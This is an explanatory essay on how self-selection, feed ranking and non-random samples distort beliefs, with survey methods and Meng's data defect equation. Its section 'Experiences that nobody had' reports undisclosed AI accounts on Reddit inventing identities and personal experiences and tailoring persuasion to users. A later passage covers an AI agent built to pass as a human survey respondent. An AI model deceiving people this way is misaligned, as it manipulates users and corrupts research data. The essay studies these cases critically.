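A few people can write many of a group's posts even when every member has a reason to speak. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a group of 774 members who came together over a sleep disorder that followed a swine flu vaccine. Only 277 members had started a discussion, and ten people had written 705 of the 1,671 posts. Someone who read 100 posts at random would read about 42 by the same ten people. If those ten were typical members, their posts would still be a fair guide to the group, though the sample would be much smaller than the number of posts suggests. If they posted so much because they were unusually ill or angry, reading more posts would not make the sample more representative.

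Heavy posters seem to differ from other people when the subject is politics. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. Participants wrote 5,819 comments, but 189 people wrote none. Among those who commented, men and people with more interest in politics commented more. People who found the discussions toxic were more likely to stay silent, but among those who commented, the ones who found them toxic wrote the most. The researchers asked about toxicity during the discussions, so heavy commenting may have partly caused the bad impression. Paying people $2 for each day they commented spread the comments more evenly, but reminding them to be civil did not.

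People are probably less likely to post about an only-child flatmate who washes up than about one who doesn't. Nobody has measured how often people post stories about only children, so the size of that difference is a guess.

### What gets shown

Sites then choose which posts to show people, often by predicting which ones they will react to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what this does on Twitter. They collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users first, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which set each came from.

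The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet it chose would be angrier than about two thirds of the chronological ones. Its choices were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed, although they slightly preferred its choices overall.

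The experiments and simulations in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) suggest one reason extreme content becomes prominent online. People with extreme views react to posts more often, so a ranking that rewards reactions moves extreme content up, where people with more moderate views see it and react to it too. The researchers used hard news, which is already divisive, so the results may not apply to complaints about washing up.

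A post's position on the page also affects how much engagement it gets. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's popular page. Posts lower down got about 40 per cent less engagement, but participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices and did not find the higher posts more trustworthy. This experiment suggests that ranking has more effect on which stories readers see than on how convincing they find them.

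Switching to a chronological feed does not undo all this. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) had 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who moved to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists and shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events, but did not move towards a different party or come to dislike their opponents more. People who moved the other way did not shift back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues think this is partly because they kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to. So the recent tweets used as the neutral comparison in the Twitter test may also have been shaped by earlier rankings.

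### How the steps combine

The effects of posting, display and memory multiply, just as noticing striking people multiplies the odds that an acquaintance has a trait. Suppose a million people have each shared a flat with one only child, and 30 per cent of those flatmates were self-centred. People are ten times as likely to post about a self-centred flatmate as about any other, the site is three times as likely to show a given reader that post, and the reader is twice as likely to remember it.

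| | Self-centred flatmates | Other flatmates | Share self-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People shared a flat with them | 300,000 | 700,000 | 30% |
| Somebody posted about them | 1,200 | 280 | 81% |
| The reader saw the post | 360 | 28 | 93% |
| The reader remembers it | 180 | 7 | 96% |

None of the three advantages is enormous, and every story is true. If 20 per cent of flatmates with brothers and sisters were self-centred and the same steps applied, 94 per cent of those the reader remembered would be self-centred. The reader would have learned only that people post about bad flatmates, which was already known.

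In practice the reader would not get that comparison, because people rarely mention that a lazy flatmate had two sisters. They mention family when they think it explains something. This can make a difference appear where there is none, as can happen when a speaker watches people without siblings more closely than others.

### From comments to commenters

Readers also misjudge how many people are behind what they see. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that surveyed 1,090 American adults. Participants were told how earlier research had defined harmful content and asked to guess how many accounts it had found posting it. The last column of the table gives the predictions of the fourth-root rule, the rough rule that fitted Americans' estimates of the size of minorities.

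| | Actual share | Average estimate | Fourth-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit accounts that posted a severely toxic comment within 18 months | 3.1% | 41% | 30% |
| Facebook users who shared false news | 8.5% | 47% | 36% |
| Facebook users who shared at least ten false articles | under 0.5% | 37% | 21% or less |

Much of the error is therefore what one would expect for any small group, as Lee and colleagues mention. The remaining 11 to 16 points may come from how people read online content, or the rule, which was fitted to a different kind of question, may not apply here.

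Participants were quite good at judging how much content came from the toxic accounts. In the first study they guessed 38 per cent of Reddit content, and the true figure was 33 per cent. But they also thought that 38 per cent of accounts were responsible, as if toxic accounts posted about as much as others. Toxic accounts actually posted about sixteen times as much as ordinary ones.

The definition of a toxic account exaggerates that contrast somewhat. An account counted if even one of its comments was severely toxic, and someone who writes a thousand comments has far more chances to post one than someone who writes ten. If both had the same one in a thousand chance of being toxic in each comment, the first would count 63 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent. The share also depends on how strictly toxicity is defined. The 3.1 per cent refers to comments that nine out of ten people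 would find severely toxic. If five out of ten were enough, 33 per cent of accounts would qualify, and the average guess would be only 8 points too high. The overestimates did not come simply from participants picturing a looser definition, though. In the second study they identified quite accurately which sample comments met the strict one, and all but eight of the 185 still overestimated how many accounts had posted such comments.

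Readers may also misjudge how strongly people feel. In a survey, the psychologist William Brady asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they wrote a message and compared their answers with how outraged they seemed to observers. Observers tended to see more outrage than the writers reported. The post about the dishes may come from someone who was mildly annoyed and enjoyed writing it.

### A million true examples

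Even if every case on a list is accurately reported, the list shows very little about how common something is. Scott Alexander's blog post *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) begins with a long series of alarming, real news stories about cardiologists, involving needless operations, sexual harassment and a hired killer. He then admits that he picked cardiologists more or less at random and knows of no evidence that they are worse than anyone else.

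The stories are easy to find because the group is large. The number of true examples available is the size of the group times the prevalence of the trait, so a trait found in 1 person in 10,000 supplies 100 true stories for every million members. Alexander's own example, which he takes from the writer Alyssa Vance, is robbery in China. If one in a thousand of a billion people is a robber, there are a million robbers to describe. At one every ten seconds, twelve hours a day, the list would take nearly eight months to read out. (Alexander says four, which understates his case.)

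If a country had 10 million only children and 40 million people with siblings, and 1 in 10,000 of each group had stolen from their parents, a website could run a true story about a different thieving only child every day for more than two and a half years. There would be four times as many thieves with siblings, but no one would think to collect their stories.

Let *N* be the size of the group, *p* the prevalence of the trait and *r* the chance that a case turns into a story the collector finds. The expected length of the list is

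*N* × *p* × *r*

If the collector finds 200 only children who steal from their parents, *p* could be 1 in 10,000, with one case in five turning up, or one half, with one case in 25,000 turning up. The collector can't tell which without knowing *r*, the share of cases that turn up. But 200 separate, verified cases among 10 million only children do prove a prevalence of at least 1 in 50,000. To show in this way that even 1 per cent of only children steal from their parents, the collector would need 100,000 such cases.

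In a small group, the minimum set by known cases can be informative. Forty verified cases in a village of 200 people establish a prevalence of at least 20 per cent, however the collector found them. Alexander complains that people seldom know how large the group is. He asks readers to imagine that they have heard a certain number of stories of police brutality and believe that America has 100,000 police officers. If they then learn that there are 500,000, they should conclude that the rate is a fifth of what they had thought, but most people have only a vague idea of the number of officers.

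He also cites a 2015 poll in which 58 per cent of likely American voters said there was a "war on police". That year was on course to have fewer officers shot dead than any year since 1887 except 2013. The reported murders were real, but yearly counts would have shown whether such murders were rising or falling.

The argument doesn't show that a group is innocent. Alexander's list doesn't rule out that cardiologists are unusually dishonest. A fairer test would be to search equally hard for stories of dishonest surgeons and dermatologists, then divide the number of stories by the number of doctors in each specialty. That works for professions, which newspapers usually report, but it would not work for only children, because newspapers seldom say whether a thief has siblings.

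### Confident strangers

Online writers often sound certain, and listeners generally find confident people more believable, which is reasonable if people are surer when they are right. Suppose speakers sound certain 80 per cent of the time when they are right and 40 per cent of the time when they are wrong. A certain tone then doubles the odds that a speaker is right. But if hesitant people don't post, or nobody shares their posts, nearly every post a reader sees will sound certain, and the reader can no longer use tone to tell true posts from false ones.

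Confidence can backfire once a speaker turns out to be wrong. In experiments on witness testimony published in 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it than when they had been unsure. After an error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible. People were apparently judging, sensibly, whether the witnesses' confidence matched their accuracy.

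People can penalise a confident source for being wrong only if they find out about the error. In 2013 Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun reported that people penalised confident advisers whose mistakes were visible. When information about accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were right. The more confident an adviser sounded, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's record, which would have shown whether the confidence was justified.

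Reading strangers' posts is much more like the version without feedback. The reader never learns whether the writer was right about only children, and may never see that writer again. The claim is also hard to prove wrong, so the writer's confidence may never backfire. After a year of living with a flatmate, the writer may be justified in being certain about that person's dishes, but sounds just as certain when generalising to everyone without siblings.

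### Experiences that nobody had

The flatmate in an online anecdote may not exist, and the account telling the story may be run by an AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. AI models wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, and another model picked one for an account to post. For some replies, the system first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts, and the moderators released the comments.

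Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of these comments from 33 accounts. In 42.9 per cent, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a past trauma. In 64.7 per cent, it appealed to personal experience. One account wrote that it worked in tech and falsely claimed to have met construction workers who could explain social problems better than most political analysts. In about a fifth of the comments, the accounts generalised from isolated cases to people in general, and in 27 per cent they made claims with unwarranted certainty.

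According to the earlier studies that Jaidka and Ahmed use for comparison, most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority, and those that do rely more on experience than on outside sources. The AI accounts appealed to experience in a far larger share of their comments, and cited laws, research and other outside sources even more often.

These comparisons are loose, since nobody has yet compared the AI comments with human comments from the same threads. An AI model did the labelling. Two people checked 400 of its labels for reasoning errors and mostly agreed with them, but Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same examples to improve their instructions, so the agreement probably overstates the labels' accuracy. The checks on the identity labels were lighter. The archive doesn't record which model wrote which comment, and the researchers had told the accounts not to prioritise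 ethics, so the percentages describe one unusual deployment and don't estimate how much of Reddit is invented. They also don't show that the made-up experiences were what persuaded people, because the same comments also contained arguments, sources and concessions.

Even one such case weakens first-person accounts as evidence. People could always lie about their flatmates, but a human liar has to write each story, and few have a reason to. Suppose half of all such accounts are invented. If ten writers work independently, the chance that all ten stories are false is 1 in 1,024, so a reader can be nearly certain that at least one of the flatmates exists. If a single operator may have produced all ten, the chance that all are false could be as high as one half. A list of accounts also can't establish a minimum prevalence unless somebody verifies the cases.

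Tailoring also weakens the common check of whether a speaker shares our situation. A parent of one child may trust a stranger who says "I'm an only child's mother too", because such a person should know. But if a program chose that identity after reading the parent's old posts, the similarity is no evidence that the stranger knows anything about raising an only child. Learning later that the story was false may not fully undo its effect on the parent, as the experiments with irrelevant stories about companies suggest.

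### What readers can still learn

People don't take everything online at face value. *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling* (Hecht, Pachur and Schulze, 2024) reports two studies with 138 and 132 British adults, who judged which of two countries Britons visit more often, or which of two health problems is more common. Participants then listed everyone they knew who had been to each country or had each problem, and said whether they were usually in touch with each person face to face, on social media or both.

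The researchers explained the answers with a model in which people consult one circle at a time, such as themselves, offline contacts or online contacts. If three offline contacts have had depression and none has had an eating disorder, the person may say that depression is more common and stop there. If the circle doesn't settle the question, they consult another. Each circle's weight affects how early people consult it, and online contacts had a lower weight than offline ones.

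This is reassuring up to a point. The online contacts were people whom participants could name and whose travels or illnesses they knew about, whereas a viral post comes from a stranger. The questions also concerned holidays and illnesses, not what kind of person somebody is. The model also implies that online contacts will matter most when offline ones provide no relevant examples, which is usually the case with rare things. Somebody with 150 acquaintances has only a 1.5 per cent chance of knowing anyone with a trait found in 1 person in 10,000.

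People can also correct their beliefs about who posts. In the third study by Lee and colleagues, with 611 participants, those who learned how few accounts post toxic comments felt better than a control group that read about Reddit's history. They also perceived less moral decline in the country and were less likely to underestimate how many Americans share their wish for less harmful content. Their cynicism and general trust in other people did not change.

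The internet's size makes a long list of cases a poor guide to how common something is, but it also makes rare things easier to find. A forum with a million readers will include about a hundred people with a trait found in one person in 10,000, which most of us will never come across. Members of the narcolepsy group could compare symptoms with hundreds of others, which hardly any of them could have done in their own town. It matters little here that ten members wrote much of what was posted. A single genuine report is enough to show that something happens, and several can help researchers decide what to ask about, as they did with menstrual changes after Covid-19 vaccination. To find out how often it happens, researchers also have to ask people who would never have posted.

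## Samples that could test a broad social claim

To find out how common a trait is, researchers have to choose whom to ask instead of waiting for people to come forward. The best way to choose depends on the claim being tested.

### Matching the design to the claim

| Claim | What could test it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Most only children are self-centred | A probability sample of only children of a stated age in a stated place | Never saying which only children the claim covers |
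| Only children are self-centred more often than people with siblings | Probability samples of both groups, with the same questions asked in the same way | Measuring one group, or measuring the two differently |
| Only children are becoming more self-centred | The same question put to a new probability sample every few years | Changing the wording between rounds |
| Being an only child makes people self-centred | Following children over time, a natural experiment or a randomised trial | Treating any difference between the groups as an effect |
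| Most people who have cut off their parents are only children | Respondent-driven sampling, because nobody has a list of such people | Finding everyone through one support group |

It can be hard to measure two groups in the same way. If teachers rate their pupils' selfishness and know which pupils have siblings, the stereotype about only children can affect the ratings of one group more than the other, so ideally the raters don't know. A test for a trend needs new people each time, because a researcher who keeps questioning the same people may mistake the effects of ageing for a change between generations.

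Causal claims are the hardest to test. Every eldest child is an only child until a brother or sister arrives, so a researcher can measure the same children before and after. All children change with age, so the researcher also needs to know how much those who remained only children changed over the same years. Comparing the two changes removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two kinds of family, but not of differences that develop over that time. For example, parents may decide to have a second child because the first has become easier to live with.

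In a natural experiment, something outside the family's control changes how many siblings a child has. If a law limits family size from a certain date, children born just before and just after that date should be alike in most other ways, unless the law changed something else too. In a randomised trial, researchers assign a treatment by chance. They cannot assign siblings, but they could test part of the narrative about never having to share by randomly assigning some only children to a playgroup that practises sharing. On average, this would balance the groups for parents' age, city life and factors nobody measured. If the playgroup worked, though, it would show only that practice helps, not that a lack of siblings had made the children selfish.

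### Drawing people at random

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling describes how the Center recruits its American panel. The Center picks addresses at random from a list of all home addresses in the United States and writes to them by post. People can answer online or by phone, and nobody can sign themselves up.

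People do not need equal chances of being chosen for a sample. If researchers pick one adult per address, someone who lives alone is twice as likely to be chosen as someone who shares with one other adult. Because the researchers know this, they can correct for it by counting the sharer's answers twice, a simple form of weighting.

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) compares random sampling to tasting soup. One spoonful is enough, however large the pot, if the soup is well stirred, and selecting a sample at random is like stirring the soup.

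The margin of error is how far a random sample's percentage is likely to be from the truth through the luck of the draw. At the usual 95 per cent level, for a prevalence *p* and *n* respondents,

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin is largest when *p* is one half, so researchers plan for that case. A margin of 5 percentage points requires *n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2, or 385 people.

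| Random respondents | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 385 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so 385 people are enough for a city or for a country of 80 million. (In a very small population the margin is slightly better than the formula implies.)

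All 385 people have to belong to the group that the claim is about. If one adult in five is an only child, researchers must question about 1,925 randomly chosen adults to find 385 only children. A national poll of 1,000 people is precise enough about the whole country but much less precise about only children, because it would include about 200 of them, with a margin of error of 7 points.

### Groups that nobody has a list of

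Address lists don't help much when the group is rare or its members would rather not identify themselves. In 1997 the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling for such groups, and it works like this:

1. Researchers interview a few members of the group and give each of them a few numbered coupons, often three, to pass on to other members they know.
2. People who bring in a coupon are interviewed in turn and receive coupons of their own. Researchers usually pay people both for taking part and for each person they recruit.
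3. After several rounds, the sample depends less on who the first few people were. The numbers on the coupons show who recruited whom.
4. People who know many other members are likelier to receive a coupon, so the researchers ask everyone how many they know and give well-connected people less weight.

Suppose researchers use this method to interview 100 people who have cut off their parents. Fifty are only children, who each know 20 others in the same position, and fifty have siblings and each know 5. The raw share of only children is 50 per cent. If each person's weight is one divided by the number of members they know, the estimate is

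(50/20) / (50/20 + 50/5) = 2.5/12.5 = 20 per cent

The correction assumes that people report those numbers accurately and hand out coupons more or less at random. The method cannot reach anyone who knows no other members, which may be common among people who have cut off their parents. Because friends recruit friends, the estimate is less precise than one from a random sample of the same size.

Researchers can estimate the size of a hidden group by asking a random sample of the public how many of its members they know. The anthropologist Russell Bernard and his colleagues developed this method to estimate how many people had died in the Mexico City earthquake of 1985. They first had to work out how many people each respondent knows, which they could do by asking about groups of known size. If 1 person in 200 is called Michael and a respondent knows three Michaels, the respondent probably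 knows about 600 people. In practice, researchers average over many such groups. If 1,000 respondents know 600,000 people between them, and 1,200 of those have cut off their parents, the estimated prevalence is 0.2 per cent.

The estimate will be too low if respondents don't know which of their acquaintances have cut off their parents, or if such people have fewer acquaintances than others do. As with asking voters about their friends, the method works only because a random sample covers many different social circles.

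### What two million volunteers are worth

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon over President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont.

Meng's paper contains an equation for errors of this kind. Suppose *n* people out of a population of *N* respond, and we use the share of respondents with a trait to estimate its prevalence. Then

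error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

- *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between having the trait and responding. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is zero if people with the trait are exactly as likely to respond as people without it, and negative if they are less likely to.
- √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) depends on what fraction of the population is missing. It is zero if everyone responds, 1 if half do, and about 10 if one person in a hundred does.
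- *σ* is the spread, or standard deviation, of the trait. For a yes-or-no trait it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is at most 0.5. If everybody were alike, it would be zero and a single respondent would be enough.

To derive the equation, let *R* be 1 for each member of the population who responded and 0 for the others, and let *X* be 1 for each member who has the trait and 0 for the others. Let *f* = *n*/*N* be the fraction who responded.

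1. The share of respondents with the trait is the population average of *R* × *X* divided by the average of *R*, which is *f*.
2. Subtracting the true prevalence, which is the average of *X*, leaves (average of *RX* − average of *R* × average of *X*) / *f*. The part in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *X*.
3. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, here *ρ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × *σ*.
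4. Dividing by *f* gives *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*, and (1 − *f*)/*f* is the same as (*N* − *n*)/*n*.

This is exact for any sample, random or not, as long as respondents answer truthfully.

Suppose 120 of the invented region's 1,200 only children fill in an online questionnaire, and 60 of them are self-centred. The sample proportion is 50 per cent and the true proportion is 30, so the error is 20 points. Here √((1,200 − 120)/120) = 3 and *σ* = √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458, so *ρ* = 0.20/(3 × 0.458) = 0.146, a weak correlation by most standards.

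Much weaker ones can do damage when the population is large. Using a survey from the 2016 American election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to the survey. He then imagined pooling all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which he guessed might cover 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. In a tied race, a correlation of −0.005 means that about 0.95 per cent of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05 per cent of everyone else:

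error = −0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = −0.025

The pooled polls would underestimate Trump's vote share by 2.5 points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of √(0.25/400), also 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. Meng's Big Data Paradox is that "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Anyone who treated the responses as random would report a margin of error of 0.06 points and be nearly certain of a wrong answer.

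Population size matters when a sample isn't random, although it hardly matters for random samples. Meng shows that the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is √(*N* − 1) × *ρ*, where *N* is the population size and *ρ* is the correlation between being in the sample and the trait being measured. If *ρ* is 0.005, the error is 0.17 standard errors for the region's 1,200 only children, which is too small to notice, and 76 standard errors for the 231.6 million eligible voters.

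Size does help when a data set covers most of the population. Meng compares a random 1 per cent survey with a 60 per cent response rate to official records that cover a non-random 80 per cent of people. The records give the better estimate as long as their *ρ* is less than about 26 times the survey's. If they covered only half the population, the limit would be about 13 times.

A sample contains no direct information about its own *ρ*, because everyone in it responded. Meng could calculate *ρ* for Trump's supporters only because the election later revealed their true share. There is no equivalent count of self-centred only children, so an online questionnaire's estimate could be out by 2 points or 20, and researchers couldn't tell which from the responses alone.

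### Surveys that overestimated vaccination

Covid-19 vaccination was another case where researchers could check survey results against a known figure. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of doses.

| Survey | Typical size | Whom it invited | Overestimate of adults with a first dose, May 2021 |
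|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | A random selection of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Random households, among the 81 per cent whose e-mail or mobile number the Census Bureau had | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from random addresses, with tablets for members who had no internet | 4.2 points |

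The Axios–Ipsos margins of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The two large surveys had tiny margins of error around inaccurate estimates. In April 2021, Delphi–Facebook's quarter of a million weekly responses estimated the national rate no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have.

All three surveys invited a selected sample, and their errors came from who was on the list and who answered. Before weighting, 45 per cent of Facebook respondents in one wave had a four-year degree or more, compared with 30 per cent of adults, and graduates were more often vaccinated. The Facebook survey did not weight its answers by education. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high. Weighting can only correct for characteristics that researchers have measured. If vaccinated people are more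 willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education, weighting by those characteristics won't correct the bias.

Small surveys are not necessarily accurate. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure. The Axios–Ipsos survey also differed in its wording, not just its sampling. It asked whether respondents knew anyone who had been vaccinated and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer.

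Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), whose group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the Facebook survey, defended it in *Big data, big problems*. Replying to an earlier draft, they agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination. But they had designed it to detect changes and compare places, and a constant bias does not distort a comparison. The survey ranked the states poorly in late March 2021, when few people were eligible and most states had similar rates. By early May its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.8 with the official one, which means it put roughly nine in ten pairs of states in the right order. In their simulations, matching the survey's ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

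Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that the survey's estimates rose along with the official figures in every state. That is weaker support than it looks, because the share of people who have ever had a first dose can only go up, so the two would be expected to rise together even if the survey were inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Researchers could therefore use the Facebook survey to tell which states were ahead, once they differed enough, but not how many people had been vaccinated or how quickly the number was growing.

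### Whether correlations survive selection

In *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander, who collected the alarming stories about cardiologists, defends internet surveys against readers who dismiss them because the respondents chose themselves. He replies that professional psychologists mostly study their own students, or whoever answers a notice offering $10. He agrees that selection bias is disastrous for a poll, since smartphone ownership among psychology students is a poor guide to ownership nationwide. But he thinks selection bias is "fine-ish" when testing a correlation. If bananas made students cleverer through some effect of potassium, they would probably do the same for other people.

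His own counterexample is that family income may have nothing to do with obesity at a good college, where nearly everyone is well off and eats in the same cafeteria. Poorer people are more often obese within the United States but thinner worldwide. He advises thinking hard about the mechanism and which other populations it should apply to.

Selection can also create a correlation that exists nowhere in the population. Suppose three websites each run a questionnaire in the invented countryside, where only children are no more often self-centred than anyone else. In every case, 5 per cent of people who have siblings and are not self-centred respond. The other response rates depend on what attracts people:

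- **Website A** triples the response of only children and also triples that of self-centred people, so self-centred only children are nine times as likely to respond.
- **Website B** triples the response of anyone who is an only child, self-centred or both. Having both reasons adds nothing.
- **Website C** asks "Are you a selfish only child? Tell us your story." Only self-centred only children are likelier to respond, by a factor of nine.

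| | Only children who respond | Of whom self-centred | People with siblings who respond | Of whom self-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the countryside | 400 | 40 (10%) | 3,200 | 320 (10%) |
| Website A | 72 | 18 (25%) | 192 | 48 (25%) |
| Website B | 60 | 6 (10%) | 192 | 48 (25%) |
| Website C | 36 | 18 (50%) | 160 | 16 (10%) |

Website A behaves as Alexander says, since both percentages are far too high but the two groups still look alike. Every respondent on all three websites told the truth, yet Website B's results would show that people without siblings are much less self-centred than other people, and Website C's that they are five times as likely to be self-centred.

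A short formula covers all three cases. Selection multiplies the ratio between the two groups' odds of being self-centred by

(*r*₁₁ × *r*₀₀) / (*r*₁₀ × *r*₀₁)

where *r*₁₁ is the response rate of self-centred only children, *r*₀₀ that of people who are neither, and *r*₁₀ and *r*₀₁ those of people who are one but not the other. For Website A this is (45 × 5)/(15 × 15) = 1, so the comparison survives. For B it is a third and for C it is nine. A correlation is safe when the two characteristics affect responding independently, each multiplying the rate by its own factor, and also when only one of them affects it at all.

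Alexander's defence is therefore sound for some surveys, and we can guess which. Having siblings can hardly have affected who responded if people came for a general questionnaire and found a question about siblings on the last page, but it may have if the invitation mentioned people without siblings. Bradley and colleagues say the researcher has to give reasons for thinking that whatever made the sample unrepresentative is unrelated to the result.

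### Missing, careless and artificial respondents

People chosen at random may still not answer. Bailey (2018), in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response*, calls non-response a large and growing problem, and warns that weighting may worsen the part of it that comes from unmeasured causes. Suppose researchers write to 4,000 randomly chosen only children, 30 per cent of whom are self-centred. If 8 per cent of the self-centred ones and 11 per cent of the others reply, the researchers will receive 96 and 308 replies, and will report that 24 per cent are self-centred, give or take 4 points. The true figure is outside that range because the margin of error covers only chance variation in who is selected.

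A low response rate does not by itself bias an estimate. If both groups had replied at 10 per cent, the estimate would have been right on average. In Meng's equation, the error depends on whether the people who reply differ in the trait from those who don't. Random selection still helps because researchers know whom they invited and can follow up with people who did not reply.

Jerit and Barabas (2023) describe how commercial firms find respondents for opt-in surveys, either from lists of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly or from visitors who click a link on a website, known as "river" sampling. The firms then fill quotas, such as a certain number of women or people over 60. Respondents are often paid, which creates a further problem because some click through as fast as they can to collect the money.

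*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 11,114 online opt-in respondents in November 2024. Eighteen per cent said yes to at least one of four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent said they had been to the International Space Station, and 6 per cent said they used a social media site that Pew had made up. Bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything. In this survey, 7 per cent of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 to 2 per cent in randomly recruited panels in an earlier Pew study.

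Careless answers distort estimates of rare traits most, because the few per cent of respondents who wrongly answer yes can outnumber those who have the trait. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) discusses an opt-in poll in which one in five young Americans appeared to think that the Holocaust was a myth. The finding made international news but was almost certainly wrong.

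Alexander's defence does not consider that careless yes answers can also create correlations. Suppose a poll reaches 1,000 honest people, 200 of them only children, and 10 per cent of both the only children and the rest say they often put themselves first. Another 75 respondents, about 7 per cent of the total, say yes to every question.

- If the poll asks "Are you an only child?", the 75 count as self-centred only children. The poll finds that 95 of 275 only children are self-centred (35 per cent) and 80 of 800 people with siblings (10 per cent).
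- If it asks "Do you have any brothers or sisters?", the 75 count as self-centred people with siblings. The poll finds 10 per cent among only children and 18 per cent among the others.

An unpaid survey of a blog's readers attracts fewer people of this kind, so the objection applies more to commercial panels than to Alexander's surveys. Mercer found that removing everyone who failed the trap questions reduced the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7 to 1 per cent. Keeping only people whom researchers could match to voter records raised it to 12 per cent, mainly because many honest respondents had declined to give their name and address.

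Artificial intelligence now adds to these problems. People can use a chatbot to help with their answers, or a program can take the whole survey without a person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reply to Westwood* that researchers often fail to distinguish the two.

Good evidence shows that some research participants use chatbots to write their answers, at rates that depend heavily on where researchers recruit them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found chatbot help in under 10 per cent of answers on Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, and over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI reduced chatbot use but did not necessarily improve the data. According to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), one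 laboratory repeatedly saw evident chatbot text, in up to 45 per cent of its submissions. In Mercer's 2024 data, only about 1 per cent of written answers looked like AI, but he could identify only the obvious ones.

Researchers disagree about programs that answer surveys on their own. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2025 paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an AI agent whose survey answers were indistinguishable from a person's. His paper proved that such fraud is possible but not that it is common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a later study in which fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies appeared to come from a machine, compared with about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspected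 old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because the flagged answers were poor and the chatbots they tested did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Xu and Malkin also found no autonomous programs among their participants.

These results are reassuring but not conclusive. Prolific paid for the larger study and employs two of its authors, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot examine the detection tool. The tool caught all 125 responses the team produced with five AI systems, but that does not establish how well it would detect responses from other systems. Rothschild and colleagues criticise Westwood in turn for withholding his code, and their team includes a Prolific employee. On the present evidence, careless or dishonest people are a bigger problem than autonomous AI, though that could change quickly.

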